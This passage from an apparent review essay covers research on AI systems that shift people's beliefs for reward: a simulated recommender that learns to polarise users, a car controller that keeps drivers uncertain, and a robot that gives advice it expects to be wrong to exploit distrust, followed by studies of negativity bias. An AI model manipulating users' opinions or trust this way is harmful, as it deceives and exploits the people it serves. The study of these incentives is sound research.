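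A single kind of influence can also be optimal only at intermediate horizons. In one of the paper's constructed examples, the system must decide at the start whether to influence someone and then keep to that choice. Leaving the person alone earns 1 per step. Influencing them loses 10 at each of the first two steps and then earns 9, with the reward falling by 1 at each later step. Influence is the better choice only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. An engineer who tested this system at horizons of 5 and 20 steps would find no incentive to influence at either.

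Even measuring a system's horizon can be difficult. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video separately, using a prediction of how long the user would keep watching during the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, repeatedly deploying such a system and retraining it on the new data makes it converge to the same policy as a planner that maximises watch time over the session. The system's effective horizon may therefore be as long as the period covered by its longest-term prediction. This weakens the distinction between click-rankers and planners, although prediction errors, changes in users' behaviour and the filtering of recommendations may keep a real feed far from the planner's policy.

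### The same numbers for a welcome change

Diana is on the couch, tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energises her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. When she is energised, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100.

Diana's problem is mathematically the same as Bob's. Many people who would object to converting Bob might approve of nudging Diana, but an objective that depends only on the numbers must treat them the same way. Maximising real-time reward over three or more steps converts Bob and nudges Diana. Following each person's initial wishes leaves Bob unconverted and Diana inactive.

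Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal according to every cognitive state the person could reach. Both examples are normatively ambiguous. They argue that even if each case has a right answer, the mathematical structure alone may not reveal it.

The formal description doesn't record whether the videos are false, or whether Diana hired the trainer because she knew she would resist. Carroll and colleagues accept that such details could separate the two cases, but they doubt that engineers could identify and measure everything relevant in a system as open-ended as a social media feed. If those details are needed to tell good influence from bad, clicks and ratings are not enough. Limiting how far or how fast the system may move people wouldn't help either, because Bob and Diana move equally far and equally fast.

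A defender of real-time reward could instead accept Bob's conversion. If the numbers are right, he gains more from the later videos than he loses from the first. This assumes that 100 points from influenced Bob are worth the same as 100 points from natural Bob, which philosophers and economists dispute. Either version of Bob could also change the result by exaggerating his scores. Over 100 steps, natural Bob could prevent his conversion by scoring the first video below −8,900. Influenced Bob could then raise his own scores to cancel this out, and the two could continue indefinitely.

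Real-time reward can also favour a change that both versions of a person oppose. In another of the paper's examples, a person normally scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions prefer the system to do nothing. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, but influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system earns more because the influenced person scores both actions higher. Since the two versions agree on what they want, this is a strong reason to doubt that real-time reward measures how well a system serves someone.

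An early abstract by Carroll and colleagues describes systems that shift people's preferences to make them "easier to satisfy". Being easy to satisfy is different from being easy to move. The version of the person who scores generously is easy to satisfy, so the planner has an incentive to produce that version, however many steps the change takes.

Other researchers look for the missing information in how a preference changes. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that AI systems should follow some changes in people's moral preferences and perhaps ignore others, and that we need to understand what caused a change to know which kind it is. A later judgement may deserve more weight if the person reached it by thinking through all the information.

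Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that influence is unavoidable because people form many of their preferences through the tools and institutions they use. Societies also shape some preferences deliberately, for example by discouraging smoking or teaching children to value fairness. Kanwal and Tran want AI systems to support preference changes that people endorse on reflection and that rest on good evidence, with limits on manipulation.

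Whether people approve of a change afterwards can't distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because Bob is as pleased with his videos once influenced as Diana is with her exercise once energised. Checking whether the videos misled Bob might distinguish the two cases.

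## Two implemented planners: a simulated news feed and a robot

Carroll and colleagues calculated the best policy for Bob from scores they had chosen. A real feed would have to discover such a policy by trial and error, without observing Bob's state of mind. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a small recommender to test whether it would find one. Roboticists have also built planners that choose actions partly for their effect on a person's beliefs or trust. In each case the researchers wrote the rules for how the person changes, and the results depend heavily on which changes those rules allow.

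### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term *user tampering* for cases where a recommender built with reinforcement learning changes a user's opinions as part of a strategy to increase engagement in the long run. They identify the incentive for this with a *causal influence diagram*, a graph of what affects what in a decision problem. Squares stand for the system's decisions, circles for facts about the world and diamonds for rewards. An arrow into a circle or diamond shows an effect, and a dashed arrow into a square shows information the system has when it decides.

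In their diagram of a feed, the system has a record of the user's past clicks, S, and makes a recommendation, A. The reward, R, depends on how the record changes. The user's opinions, θ, are not in the record, but they affect what the user clicks on. Two kinds of path therefore lead from a recommendation to a reward:

A₁ → S₂ → R₁

A₁ → θ₂ → S₃ → R₂

On the first path, the system recommends something and the user clicks on it, as the designers intended. On the second, the recommendation changes the user's opinions, which then affect the next click.

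A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on any circle in the diagram that lies on a path from a decision to a reward, so the feed has one on the user's opinions. This means only that a change of opinion could affect the reward, and it would be true even if every possible change reduced clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans say the system also has an *instrumental goal* if it can bring about a particular change that raises its expected reward. They call user tampering "learnable" when the system has such a goal for the user's opinions. The diagram contains no numbers, so it can't show which change would raise the expected reward or whether any would.

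The second definition concerns what a trained system does. It compares the system's policy with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on opinions. If the two policies differ in what they recommend in at least one situation, the system *exploits* user tampering. This is a formal version of the test that a participant in the online discussion about YouTube proposed.

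The definition covers systems that take account of their effects on people, including those that do so to avoid changing them. In the clickbait example, the far-sighted feed showed ordinary news because clickbait would have destroyed the user's trust. If clickbait had no effect on trust, the same feed would show clickbait. Because its policy would change in this way, the feed counts as exploiting user tampering even though it leaves the user's trust intact.

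Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish user tampering from *reward tampering*, in which a system interferes with how it scores outcomes. In user tampering, the scoring stays the same but the user changes. A polarised user's click adds one point to the feed's score, like anyone else's, but polarisation has made that click more likely. Some proposed remedies for reward tampering require that the hidden quantity they protect doesn't affect what the system observes next. A feed that learns from clicks can't meet this condition, because the hidden quantity is the user's opinions, which affect clicks.

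They conclude that any commercially viable recommender built entirely with reinforcement learning will almost unavoidably be able to learn user tampering. Such a system plans ahead and is rewarded based on users' behaviour, and they think it implausible that a company would give up either feature. By their definition, though, tampering is learnable only if some achievable change of opinion raises the reward, and finding out whether one does requires evidence about users.

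### Thirty recommendations to five kinds of user

In their simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time. Each comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and each click earns one point. There are five users, who start with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
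| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Articles from the opposing side polarise the left-wing and right-wing users. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing articles changes to

new θ = min(p × old θ, 0.75)

and the same happens to right-wing users who see left-wing articles. The *polarisation factor*, p, is a random number. The paper's Appendix B requires its average to be above 1 but doesn't give a value. The appendix also sets the cap at 1.0, whereas the main text uses 0.75 so that no user ends up clicking on everything from their own side.

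The recommender learned by *Q-learning*, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation and revises the estimate after every step. It observed only how many articles it had shown from each source and how many of those the user had clicked on. Kasirzadeh and Evans used the basic version, which provably converges to the best policy. Industrial systems use a version with neural networks, which might have settled on a harmless policy even if tampering brought more reward. Their experiment is therefore a good test of whether tampering is the best strategy in this small simulation, but a weaker test of whether an industrial system would find it.

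After training, the researchers ran the policy 10,000 times on each user. With the left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed what kind of user it had. It then switched to right-wing articles, mainly in the second quarter, although these users rarely clicked on them. Finally, it returned to left-wing articles, which received the extra clicks.

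The gain from this strategy depends on p. Suppose p is always 1.1 and the system has already identified the strong left-wing user. Showing 30 left-wing articles would bring an average of 12 clicks. Showing 7 right-wing articles first would bring only 0.7 clicks, but would raise the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles to the cap. The remaining 23 articles would then bring 17.25 clicks, for a total of 17.95. The gain is larger for the moderate left-wing user, for whom showing 10 right-wing articles and then 20 left-wing ones raises the total from 9 clicks to 16.

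If p were below about 1.026, however, the best policy for the strong left-wing user would be to show only left-wing articles. With 10 recommendations instead of 30, polarising this user would be worthwhile only if p were above about 1.083.

### What the simulation proves

The experiment shows that a standard learning method can discover a strategy that changes users for a later gain, even when its designers give it no information that users change. The simulation can't show that a feed would polarise users rather than moderate them, because none of its articles makes a user less polarised. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their model as greatly simplified and meant it to test whether a system would tamper with users when polarisation was possible.

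The system polarises users because polarised users click more. If p were below 1, opposing articles would moderate users and reduce their clicks on their own side's articles, so the best policy would be to stop showing opposing articles once the system had identified the user. The system would not choose articles to moderate users, even if moderating them were easy. The simulation also treats left and right identically, so it gives no reason to expect a push toward either party.

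The centrist user is a rough control, because the polarising rule doesn't apply to centrists. The trained policy showed no sign of tampering with them, which supports the view that the system showed opposing articles to the other users because of the effect those articles had on them. Training the same system with p fixed at 1 would be a more direct version of the counterfactual test.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the policy with a crude baseline, which made random recommendations for the first third of the session and then kept to whichever source had the highest click rate. It earned similar reward. The baseline polarises people too, so this result doesn't show that tampering brings little benefit. Its 10 random recommendations show a left-wing user about 3 right-wing articles on average, and it later gets extra clicks on left-wing ones as a result. A system can therefore gain reward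 from polarising people without planning to change them.

### Do opposing views polarise people?

The polarising rule is based on field research on social media. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow, for a month, an automated account that retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and others on the opposing side. Republicans in this group ended up 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale than those in the control group. Democrats moved a statistically insignificant 0.02 points in the liberal direction.

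The simulation goes well beyond this result. It polarises both sides, while Bail and colleagues found a significant effect only among Republicans. They measured opinions about policy, whereas the simulation changes the probability of a click. The accounts sent about 720 messages over the month, so each had a tiny effect on average. Among the 53 Republicans who correctly answered every question about the messages, the estimated effect was much larger, at 0.60 points. Bail and colleagues didn't study independents, so their experiment offers no evidence that centrists are immovable. They also warned that opposing views may not increase polarisation in all settings, and couldn't identify what caused the effect.

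Later studies mostly suggest the opposite. Levy's *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), a field experiment on Facebook, found that news from the opposing side reduced hostility toward the other party but had no detectable effect on political opinions. Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from opposing outlets, even when people had subscribed to those outlets. A feed following the simulated strategy would have shown partisan users more of these posts for a while.

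In *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025) ran a longer experiment with 4,720 people in Türkiye. For seven months, they encouraged government supporters to follow anti-government outlets and government opponents to follow pro-government ones. They found little evidence that this polarised either group. On a five-point scale, anti-government outlets lowered affinity for the ruling party by 0.14 and pro-government outlets raised it by 0.19.

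These effects were similar in size, but only the pro-government outlets still affected partisan attitudes a year later. Bowles and colleagues attribute the difference to the outlets rather than the audiences, since the pro-government outlets covered a broader range of stories. Four months into the experiment, people assigned to pro-government outlets were slightly more negative about the ruling party, but this had reversed by the end. A one-month study, like the one on Twitter, might detect an initial backlash and miss what follows.

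Other experiments have found small reductions in polarisation or none. Bowles and colleagues describe a study by Broockman and Kalla (2025) in which regular Fox News viewers watched CNN for a month. Their views on the topics covered became more moderate, but the effect faded after two months. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested alternative feed rankings. Adding politically balanced news to people's feeds lowered hostility between parties by 0.044 standard deviations. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) found that people's views became less polarised after they talked to a chatbot that argued against their most polarised positions.

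*Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) uses a similar model. It includes an effect that pushes people away from opposing views, but calls it "empirically contested". Assuming instead that people become more extreme by reading their own side's posts would not clearly be better, because Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reported evidence against that too in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*.

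On this evidence, seeing opposing views probably makes the average person slightly less hostile or has little effect. If so, the strategy in the simulation would fail for most users. It might still work on a minority, and a planner that first learns each user's type could use the strategy only on them. None of these experiments estimates p, which would require measuring how seeing an opposing post changes a person's later clicks on their own side's posts.

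### A car that keeps drivers uncertain

Robots that share space with people have a different problem, because people learn to anticipate them. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), Sagheb, Mun and colleagues had 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator each meet an autonomous car 36 times. The car chose its moves on the assumption that people would always respond the same way. People often yielded at first, but by the end they had learned to ignore or avoid the car. To address this, the researchers made the car less predictable.

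In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) designed a controller that balances influence against trust when a car repeatedly has to merge in front of the same driver. They model the driver as having a slowly changing belief, φ, and a faster-changing strategy. The belief runs from 0 if the driver thinks the car is assertive to 1 if the driver thinks it will give way. The strategy determines how much the driver values making progress over avoiding a collision. Drivers who expect the car to give way drive more aggressively.

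The controller chooses between plans partly by comparing two costs:

influence cost = 0.8(1 − H)² + 0.2φ²

trust cost = 0.9H² + 0.1(1 − φ)²

H is the driver's uncertainty about whether the car will give way, ranging from 0 when the driver is sure either way to 1 when φ is 0.5. The trust cost is lowest when the driver is sure that the car will give way. The influence cost is lowest when φ is about one-third, meaning the driver is unsure but leans toward expecting an assertive car. Plans that do too badly on safety or on completing the merge get a penalty so large that the controller effectively rules them out.

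This planner computes only five seconds ahead, while the driver's belief carries over from one merge to the next, so it can't account for how unsettling the driver now will make later merges easier. Mun and colleagues recognized this effect and added the driver's uncertainty directly to the planner's objective. In this respect the car is closer to a directed persuader than to the simulated feed, whose strategy emerged through training.

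This model tracks predictability in place of trust, so it doesn't make trust easier to lose than to gain. The driver's belief follows the rule from the worked calculation, but with a single step size of 0.25, so evidence that the car is assertive moves the belief as readily as evidence that it gives way. The simulated driver's behaviour is asymmetric, however. Once the driver has been fairly sure about the car for six seconds, they abruptly start driving aggressively, whereas uncertainty makes them cautious only gradually. The easier change, to aggressive driving, blocks the merge, so the car has to keep counteracting it.

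In simulation, drivers covered 22 percent less distance when the controller minimised only the influence cost than when it minimised only the trust cost. A third version, predictable but assertive, slowed drivers no more than the trust version did. The car's influence came from uncertainty rather than a reputation for assertiveness.

Thirty people then drove in the simulator, completed 20 merges with each of three controllers, and rated their trust in each one from 1 to 7. The median rating was 5 for the trust version and 2 for the influence version. The third version was adaptive and switched to influence when fewer than 60 percent of its last five merges had succeeded or when the driver seemed to expect it to give way. It held drivers back about as well as the influence version and received a median rating of 3. The ratings show that unpredictability reduces trust, but they don't show how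 quickly trust fell or whether it would recover.

### A robot that benefits from distrust

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, do make trust easier to lose than to gain. In their model, a person's expected trust in a robot is

trust = α / (α + β)

where α represents good experiences and β bad ones. Each success adds 10 to α and each failure adds 20 to β. They chose these weights because earlier research on automation had found that failures affect trust more than successes do, as psychologists have found for negative information more generally.

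The formula makes high trust harder to maintain than low trust. If trust is at one-third, one success makes up for a failure. At one-half it takes two successes, and at two-thirds it takes four. In the long run, trust in a robot that is right two-thirds of the time would end up at one-half.

Guo and colleagues simulate a robot and a person searching 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site first and recommends whether the person should wear heavy protective gear. Wearing it takes time, but going without it is dangerous if there is a threat. The robot plans its recommendations to minimize the total loss of health and time across all the remaining sites.

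The robot study compares two assumptions about what people do when they don't trust the robot. In the *disuse* model, people ignore the recommendation and rely on a less accurate intelligence report. In the *reverse psychology* model, they do the opposite of what the robot recommends.

Under reverse psychology, low trust is almost as useful to the robot as high trust. If someone reliably does the opposite, the robot can get them to wear the gear by recommending that they leave it off. The least useful level of trust is 0.5, where the person is equally likely to follow the recommendation or do the reverse. From there, the robot gains by moving trust in either direction, and a failure moves it about twice as far as a success. The best policy is therefore to give advice the robot expects to be wrong, even when trust is slightly above 0.5. This bias disappears at the last site, where future trust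 no longer matters.

The robot's situation matches the first row of the swap test, where the payoffs at both ends were equal and the planner pushed in the easier direction. Swapping the weights on success and failure should make the robot build trust from the same starting point. The robot is a clearer case of asymmetric updating determining the direction than the simulated feed, where polarised users clicked more.

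In the disuse model, failures still count twice as much as successes, but the robot doesn't manipulate anyone. It does better when people follow its advice, because its sensors are more accurate than the report. The robot therefore has to avoid the easier direction, losing trust, much as the far-sighted feed had to avoid clickbait. When Guo and colleagues had the robot's planner treat the report as accurate, low trust became more valuable than high trust.

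They also ran each version of the whole mission 10,000 times. The table gives results for an accurate robot that starts with trust at 0.33. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Robot's assumption about people | How people actually behave | Average score | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | −768 | 0.22 |
| Disuse | Disuse | −711 | 0.48 |
| Reverse psychology | Disuse | −809 | 0.22 |
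| Reverse psychology, with a bonus for building trust | Reverse psychology | −833 | 0.35 |

When people did use reverse psychology and the robot assumed they did, the team did better if trust started low; it scored −798 if trust began at 0.67. The bonus in the last row rewards the robot for correct recommendations. It is worth about 30 points at the first site and almost nothing by the last. The bonus stopped the robot from seeking distrust when trust was near 0.5, but it lowered the team's score by 65 points when trust began at 0.33.

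No people took part in these simulations, and the evidence that Guo and colleagues cite for reverse psychology comes from interactions between humans. In the third row, where the planner wrongly assumes reverse psychology, the robot drives trust down to 0.22 so that the simulated people will do the opposite of what it recommends. They ignore the recommendations instead, and the team scores 98 points worse than it would have with the correct assumption.

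## Negative headlines and the psychology of negativity bias

Guo and colleagues made their simulated people lose trust twice as fast as they gained it, partly because psychologists had found that negative information affects people more than positive information. If this is true in general, a planner can usually push people toward distrust and hostility more easily than toward trust and goodwill. Psychologists have a lot of evidence on negativity bias, but the largest experiments measure clicks, which reflect attention rather than belief change.

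### Clicks on negative headlines

Upworthy, an American website that helped pioneer clickbait, tested headlines on its readers. For each test, the site chose one article on its homepage, randomly showed each visitor one of several headlines for it, and recorded who clicked (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023, *Linguistic effects on news headline success*). Researchers can now study 32,487 tests that Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015.

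*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 tests, each comparing at least two headlines for the same story. The tests therefore compared ways of wording a story rather than good and bad news. They covered 53,699 headlines, which Upworthy showed 205 million times and readers clicked 2.8 million times. The study used a standard dictionary to identify negative words, such as "wrong" and "awful", and positive ones, such as "love" and "beautiful".

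In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39 percent, so one more negative word added roughly 3 clicks for every 10,000 times a headline appeared. Other differences in wording can matter much more. In one test, two headlines for the same story each contained one negative word ("crushed" and "troubling"), but their click rates were 1.10 and 0.66 percent.

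Words associated with sadness raised the click rate, words associated with fear or joy lowered it, and the result for anger was inconclusive. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that fear and anger would both attract clicks, because earlier studies had linked them to sharing. They suggest that clicks and shares may differ because clicking is private, while people share stories partly to show others what they stand for. In an exploratory analysis, headlines that combined emotions into outrage or disapproval did get more clicks.

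The main finding has held up well. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, reproduced the original numbers exactly, then used two large language models to judge the meaning of each headline instead of counting words. Negative headlines still got more clicks, but positive ones no longer got fewer. In their *Response to Replication Report of "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"* (2025), Robertson and colleagues wrote that the new analysis made them much more confident in their main conclusion. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, examined 43,932 of the headlines and found that negative language and references to social groups each added to a headline's appeal. All these studies use the same archive, so they can't show whether readers of other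 sites or today's readers would respond the same way.

A ranking algorithm that maximises clicks can exploit this preference without changing the people who click. Robertson and colleagues made no claims about what readers felt. They also had no data on individual readers, so their results can't show whether a sad headline changed anyone's beliefs, or whether people who read many sad stories clicked more the following month.

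A small difference in attention would also have little effect on beliefs by itself. Suppose that people in the worked calculation moved equally far for hostile and friendly posts, but read 2.3 percent more of the hostile ones. A feed split evenly between the two would then leave the average attitude at about −0.01 on the scale from −1 to +1, compared with −0.33 when hostile posts moved people twice as far.

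### Does negative information also move people further?

Two reviews from 2001 argued that the bias extends well beyond attention. Rozin and Royzman's *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* divides negativity bias into four parts. First, a negative event may have more impact than an equally large positive one. Losing $100, for example, hurts more than finding $100 pleases. Second, dread of a bad event may grow faster than hope for a good one as the event approaches. Third, a mixture of good and bad may seem worse than the sum of its parts. For example, a cockroach ruins a meal, but good food can't make a plate of cockroaches appetising. Fourth, people make finer distinctions among bad things than among good ones.

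The last of these may help explain why online discussions turn sour. Petrova (2026), in *Reddit analysis provides new insight into why online groups become more negative*, describes research by Hongkai Mao and Joshua Conrad Jackson on Reddit comments. They concluded that threads become more negative as they grow because users want to say something distinctive, which is easier to do with a negative comment. If so, a feed would receive plenty of negative material even if it ranked posts at random.

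*Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, a narrative review by Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, covers research on relationships, learning, emotions and first impressions. They concluded that bad impressions form faster than good ones and are harder to disprove. They found hardly any exceptions to the greater power of bad, though good events can prevail by outnumbering bad ones. The review doesn't estimate how much stronger bad is, and it includes many studies in which researchers couldn't check that the good and bad events were equally strong.

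Bodily reactions measure response more directly, but they are not beliefs. Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019), in *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, showed news videos to more than 1,000 people in 17 countries and recorded their heartbeat and the sweat on their skin. According to the University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content*, participants reacted more strongly on average to negative stories. The difference was not statistically significant in every country, and it varied greatly from person to person. The researchers concluded that positive news also has a large audience. This variation may matter more than the average for a planner that can learn about each user separately.

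Dubèl and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment in the Netherlands, reported in *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir*. FORRT, which keeps a database of replications, lists the result as a success, but Dubèl and colleagues call their support for the original finding "suggestive". They found that negative news made people sweat more, but that positive news can make people report feeling more aroused. A researcher who used a questionnaire instead of sensors might have reported a positivity bias.

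Negative information can also affect people's attention or mood without changing their judgements. *Negativity Bias in Media Multitasking* describes a theory by Yechiam and Hochman in which losses draw more attention than equal gains even when people value the two equally. In the second experiment of *Negative news exposure does not affect risk or ambiguity aversion*, 229 people watched either a negative or a neutral news video. The negative video raised viewers' average score for bad mood from 13.4 to 18.9 but did not make them less willing to take risks. The neutral video had no detectable effect on mood. Positive news may not even change mood. *Staying informed without a cost* found no difference between positive and neutral news in young adults' mood, their hormonal response to stress or what they remembered the next day.

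Negative reactions do not always last longer than positive ones. *Life Is Pleasant—and Memory Helps to Keep It That Way!* (Walker, Skowronski and Thompson, 2003) reviews evidence that the feelings attached to bad memories fade faster than those attached to good ones. Someone may therefore remember an insult for years after the anger it caused has disappeared.

### Why trust falls faster than it rises

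Trust seems to be the clearest case of an attitude that is easier to lower than to raise. *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, draws on a survey in which 103 college students imagined living near a nuclear power plant. They read 45 invented news items about it and rated how much each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. The items that lowered trust had much larger effects than those that raised it. Almost the only item that raised trust substantially was the creation of a local citizens' board with the legal power to close the plant.

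Slovic gave several reasons for the difference. Harmful events are more visible than the uneventful days that make up a good safety record. People also give harmful events more weight, and they find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Distrust also keeps people away from the experiences that might restore their trust.

The students rated how they expected to react, so Slovic's evidence doesn't show how their trust would have changed after a real accident. White and Eiser (2005) found in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Perception as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* that the size of the asymmetry depended on whether people read about specific events or general policies, and on how dangerous they considered the industry.

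Some of the asymmetry may be reasonable. Suppose that honest treasurers misuse a club's money in 1 percent of years and dishonest ones do so in 20 percent. If a member thinks a new treasurer is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, one year of misuse should make the member 95 percent sure that the treasurer is dishonest. One clean year instead should lower the estimate only from 50 to 45 percent, because dishonest treasurers also have many clean years. After a year of misuse, about 14 clean years would bring the estimate back to 50 percent.

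This member isn't showing asymmetric updating, because a year of misuse is much stronger evidence than a clean year. That distinction matters for deciding whether people are biased, but it matters less for a planner, because a feed can still lower trust with one true story about a theft more easily than it can raise trust with 14 true stories about honest accounting.

The same reasoning implies that good news can sometimes have more influence than bad. Skowronski and Carlston (1987), in *Social Judgment and Social Memory*, argued that people give most weight to the behaviour that best separates one type of person from another. Dishonest people often act honestly, so an honest act reveals less about someone's honesty than a lie does. Solving a very hard problem reveals more about intelligence than making a foolish mistake, because clever people sometimes make such mistakes but people with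 little ability can rarely solve very hard problems. In their experiments, people gave more weight to bad behaviour when judging honesty and to good performance when judging intelligence. It might therefore be easier for a planner to make a politician seem dishonest than honest to a user, but easier to make the politician seem clever than stupid.

### How avoidance preserves bad impressions

A negative belief can also outlast a positive one even when people respond equally to good and bad experiences. *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (Denrell, 2005) shows how this follows from people's choices about whom to meet again.

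1. Someone forms an impression from a few experiences, some of which are misleading by chance.
2. If the impression is good, they come back. Further experience will tend to correct a mistake.
3. If the impression is bad, they stay away. They learn nothing more, so a mistake remains.

Suppose Maria meets 100 supporters of the other party, of whom 50 are pleasant company and 50 are not. She misjudges one in five people in each group, so she likes 40 of the pleasant people and 10 of the unpleasant ones, and dislikes the remaining 10 pleasant and 40 unpleasant people.

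Suppose Maria arranges a second meeting only with the 50 people she likes, and that a second meeting always reveals the truth. She starts to dislike the 10 unpleasant people she had misjudged, but she never meets the 10 pleasant people she misjudged again, so she keeps disliking them. She ends up disliking 60 of the 100 people, although only 50 are unpleasant, and all of her remaining mistakes are negative. If she had met everyone twice, she would have corrected all of her mistakes.

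*Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004) reports this pattern in a computer game. Players saw beans of different shapes with different numbers of speckles and decided whether to eat each one. Good beans added energy, bad beans removed it, and players learned a bean's value only by eating it. Players later identified the bad beans more accurately than the good ones, because they had wrongly avoided many good beans and never learned that they were good. When the game also revealed the value of beans that players refused, this difference disappeared.

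If avoidance preserves bad impressions, those impressions should be easy to correct when people have to keep observing the person. Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018) reported evidence for this in *Beliefs about bad people are volatile*. Participants repeatedly predicted whether a stranger would give someone painful electric shocks in exchange for money, and saw the stranger's choice each time. They were less certain about strangers who behaved badly than about those who behaved well, and changed their minds about the badly behaved strangers more quickly. Baumeister and colleagues had concluded that bad impressions resist correction. The two findings are compatible if bad impressions change easily while people keep seeing new evidence, but last a long time in ordinary life, where people can avoid those they dislike.

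A feed controls much of what its users encounter, so it can strengthen or weaken this mechanism. If a user skips the first post from an unfamiliar source and the feed never shows that source again, a mistaken bad impression becomes permanent. This can happen even if the feed does no planning and has no information about the user's beliefs. Showing the source a few more times would correct some of these mistakes but lose some clicks. Similarly, a planner that has made a user suspicious of a group may have to do little to keep them suspicious, because the user will avoid contrary evidence on their own.

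### Optimism about one's own future

When people think about their own future, good news may move them more than bad news. In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) asked 19 people to estimate their chances of suffering 80 misfortunes, such as burglary or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, participants saw how often the event happened to people in similar circumstances, and they later estimated their own chances again. A figure lower than they had expected changed their estimates more than a higher one did.

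Punit Shah and colleagues (2016) argued in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* that this method can make perfectly rational people look optimistic. One of their objections is to how it classifies news as good or bad. Suppose a woman puts her risk of a disease at 20 percent, because she believes the average risk is 40 percent and knows that she is healthier than average. She then learns that the average is only 30 percent. The method counts this as bad news, since 30 is higher than 20. But the disease is rarer than she thought, so her own estimate should fall to about 14 percent by Bayes' rule, if her good health protects her as much as she believed. The experiment would record this correct revision as ignoring bad news.

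Garrett and Sharot (2017) replied in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* that the bias survived several changes to the method, including some that accounted for people's beliefs about the average risk. In *Optimism where there is none*, Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) used the standard method with events that were neither good nor bad and still found asymmetric updating. Optimism can't explain a difference between two kinds of neutral news, so the method probably produces at least part of the effect. Their result doesn't rule out a smaller real bias in beliefs about misfortunes.

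People's tendency to change their beliefs more in response to good news than bad, if it is real, also depends on their circumstances. Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018), in *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, found that this bias disappeared when people felt threatened, both in a laboratory and among firefighters on duty, because they became more responsive to bad news. A feed that frightened its users might therefore make later bad news more persuasive, although the experiments did not involve feeds.

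### Learning from rewards

Experiments on learning from rewards avoid the difficulty with estimates of risk because the researchers control every outcome. In a typical task, people repeatedly choose between two symbols, each of which gives a reward with a fixed probability that they have to discover. Researchers then fit the rule from the worked calculation to the participants' choices. Here the rule updates the value of a symbol instead of an attitude, with separate step sizes for outcomes that are better and worse than expected.

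Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning*, found that people learn with a larger step size from better outcomes. People who learn this way overvalue what they choose. If the step sizes were 0.2 for a win worth 1 and 0.1 for a loss worth 0, they would come to value a symbol that won half the time at two-thirds on average, instead of one-half.

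People may be biased toward believing they chose well, rather than toward good news in general. In a later study by some of the same researchers, *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2017), people also saw what the symbol they hadn't chosen would have paid, and bad outcomes for that symbol had a larger effect than good ones. This result and the earlier one both support the choice the person had just made. By this account, people's beliefs move more easily when the news, good or bad, supports a choice they have already made.

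Other tasks have given the opposite result for chosen options. Gershman (2015), in *Do learning rates adapt to the distribution of rewards?*, mostly found larger step sizes for disappointing outcomes, possibly because participants disliked risk. Small changes in a task can apparently reverse the asymmetry, so any of these results is hard to apply to a news feed, where people aren't paid after each post.

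### Political attacks

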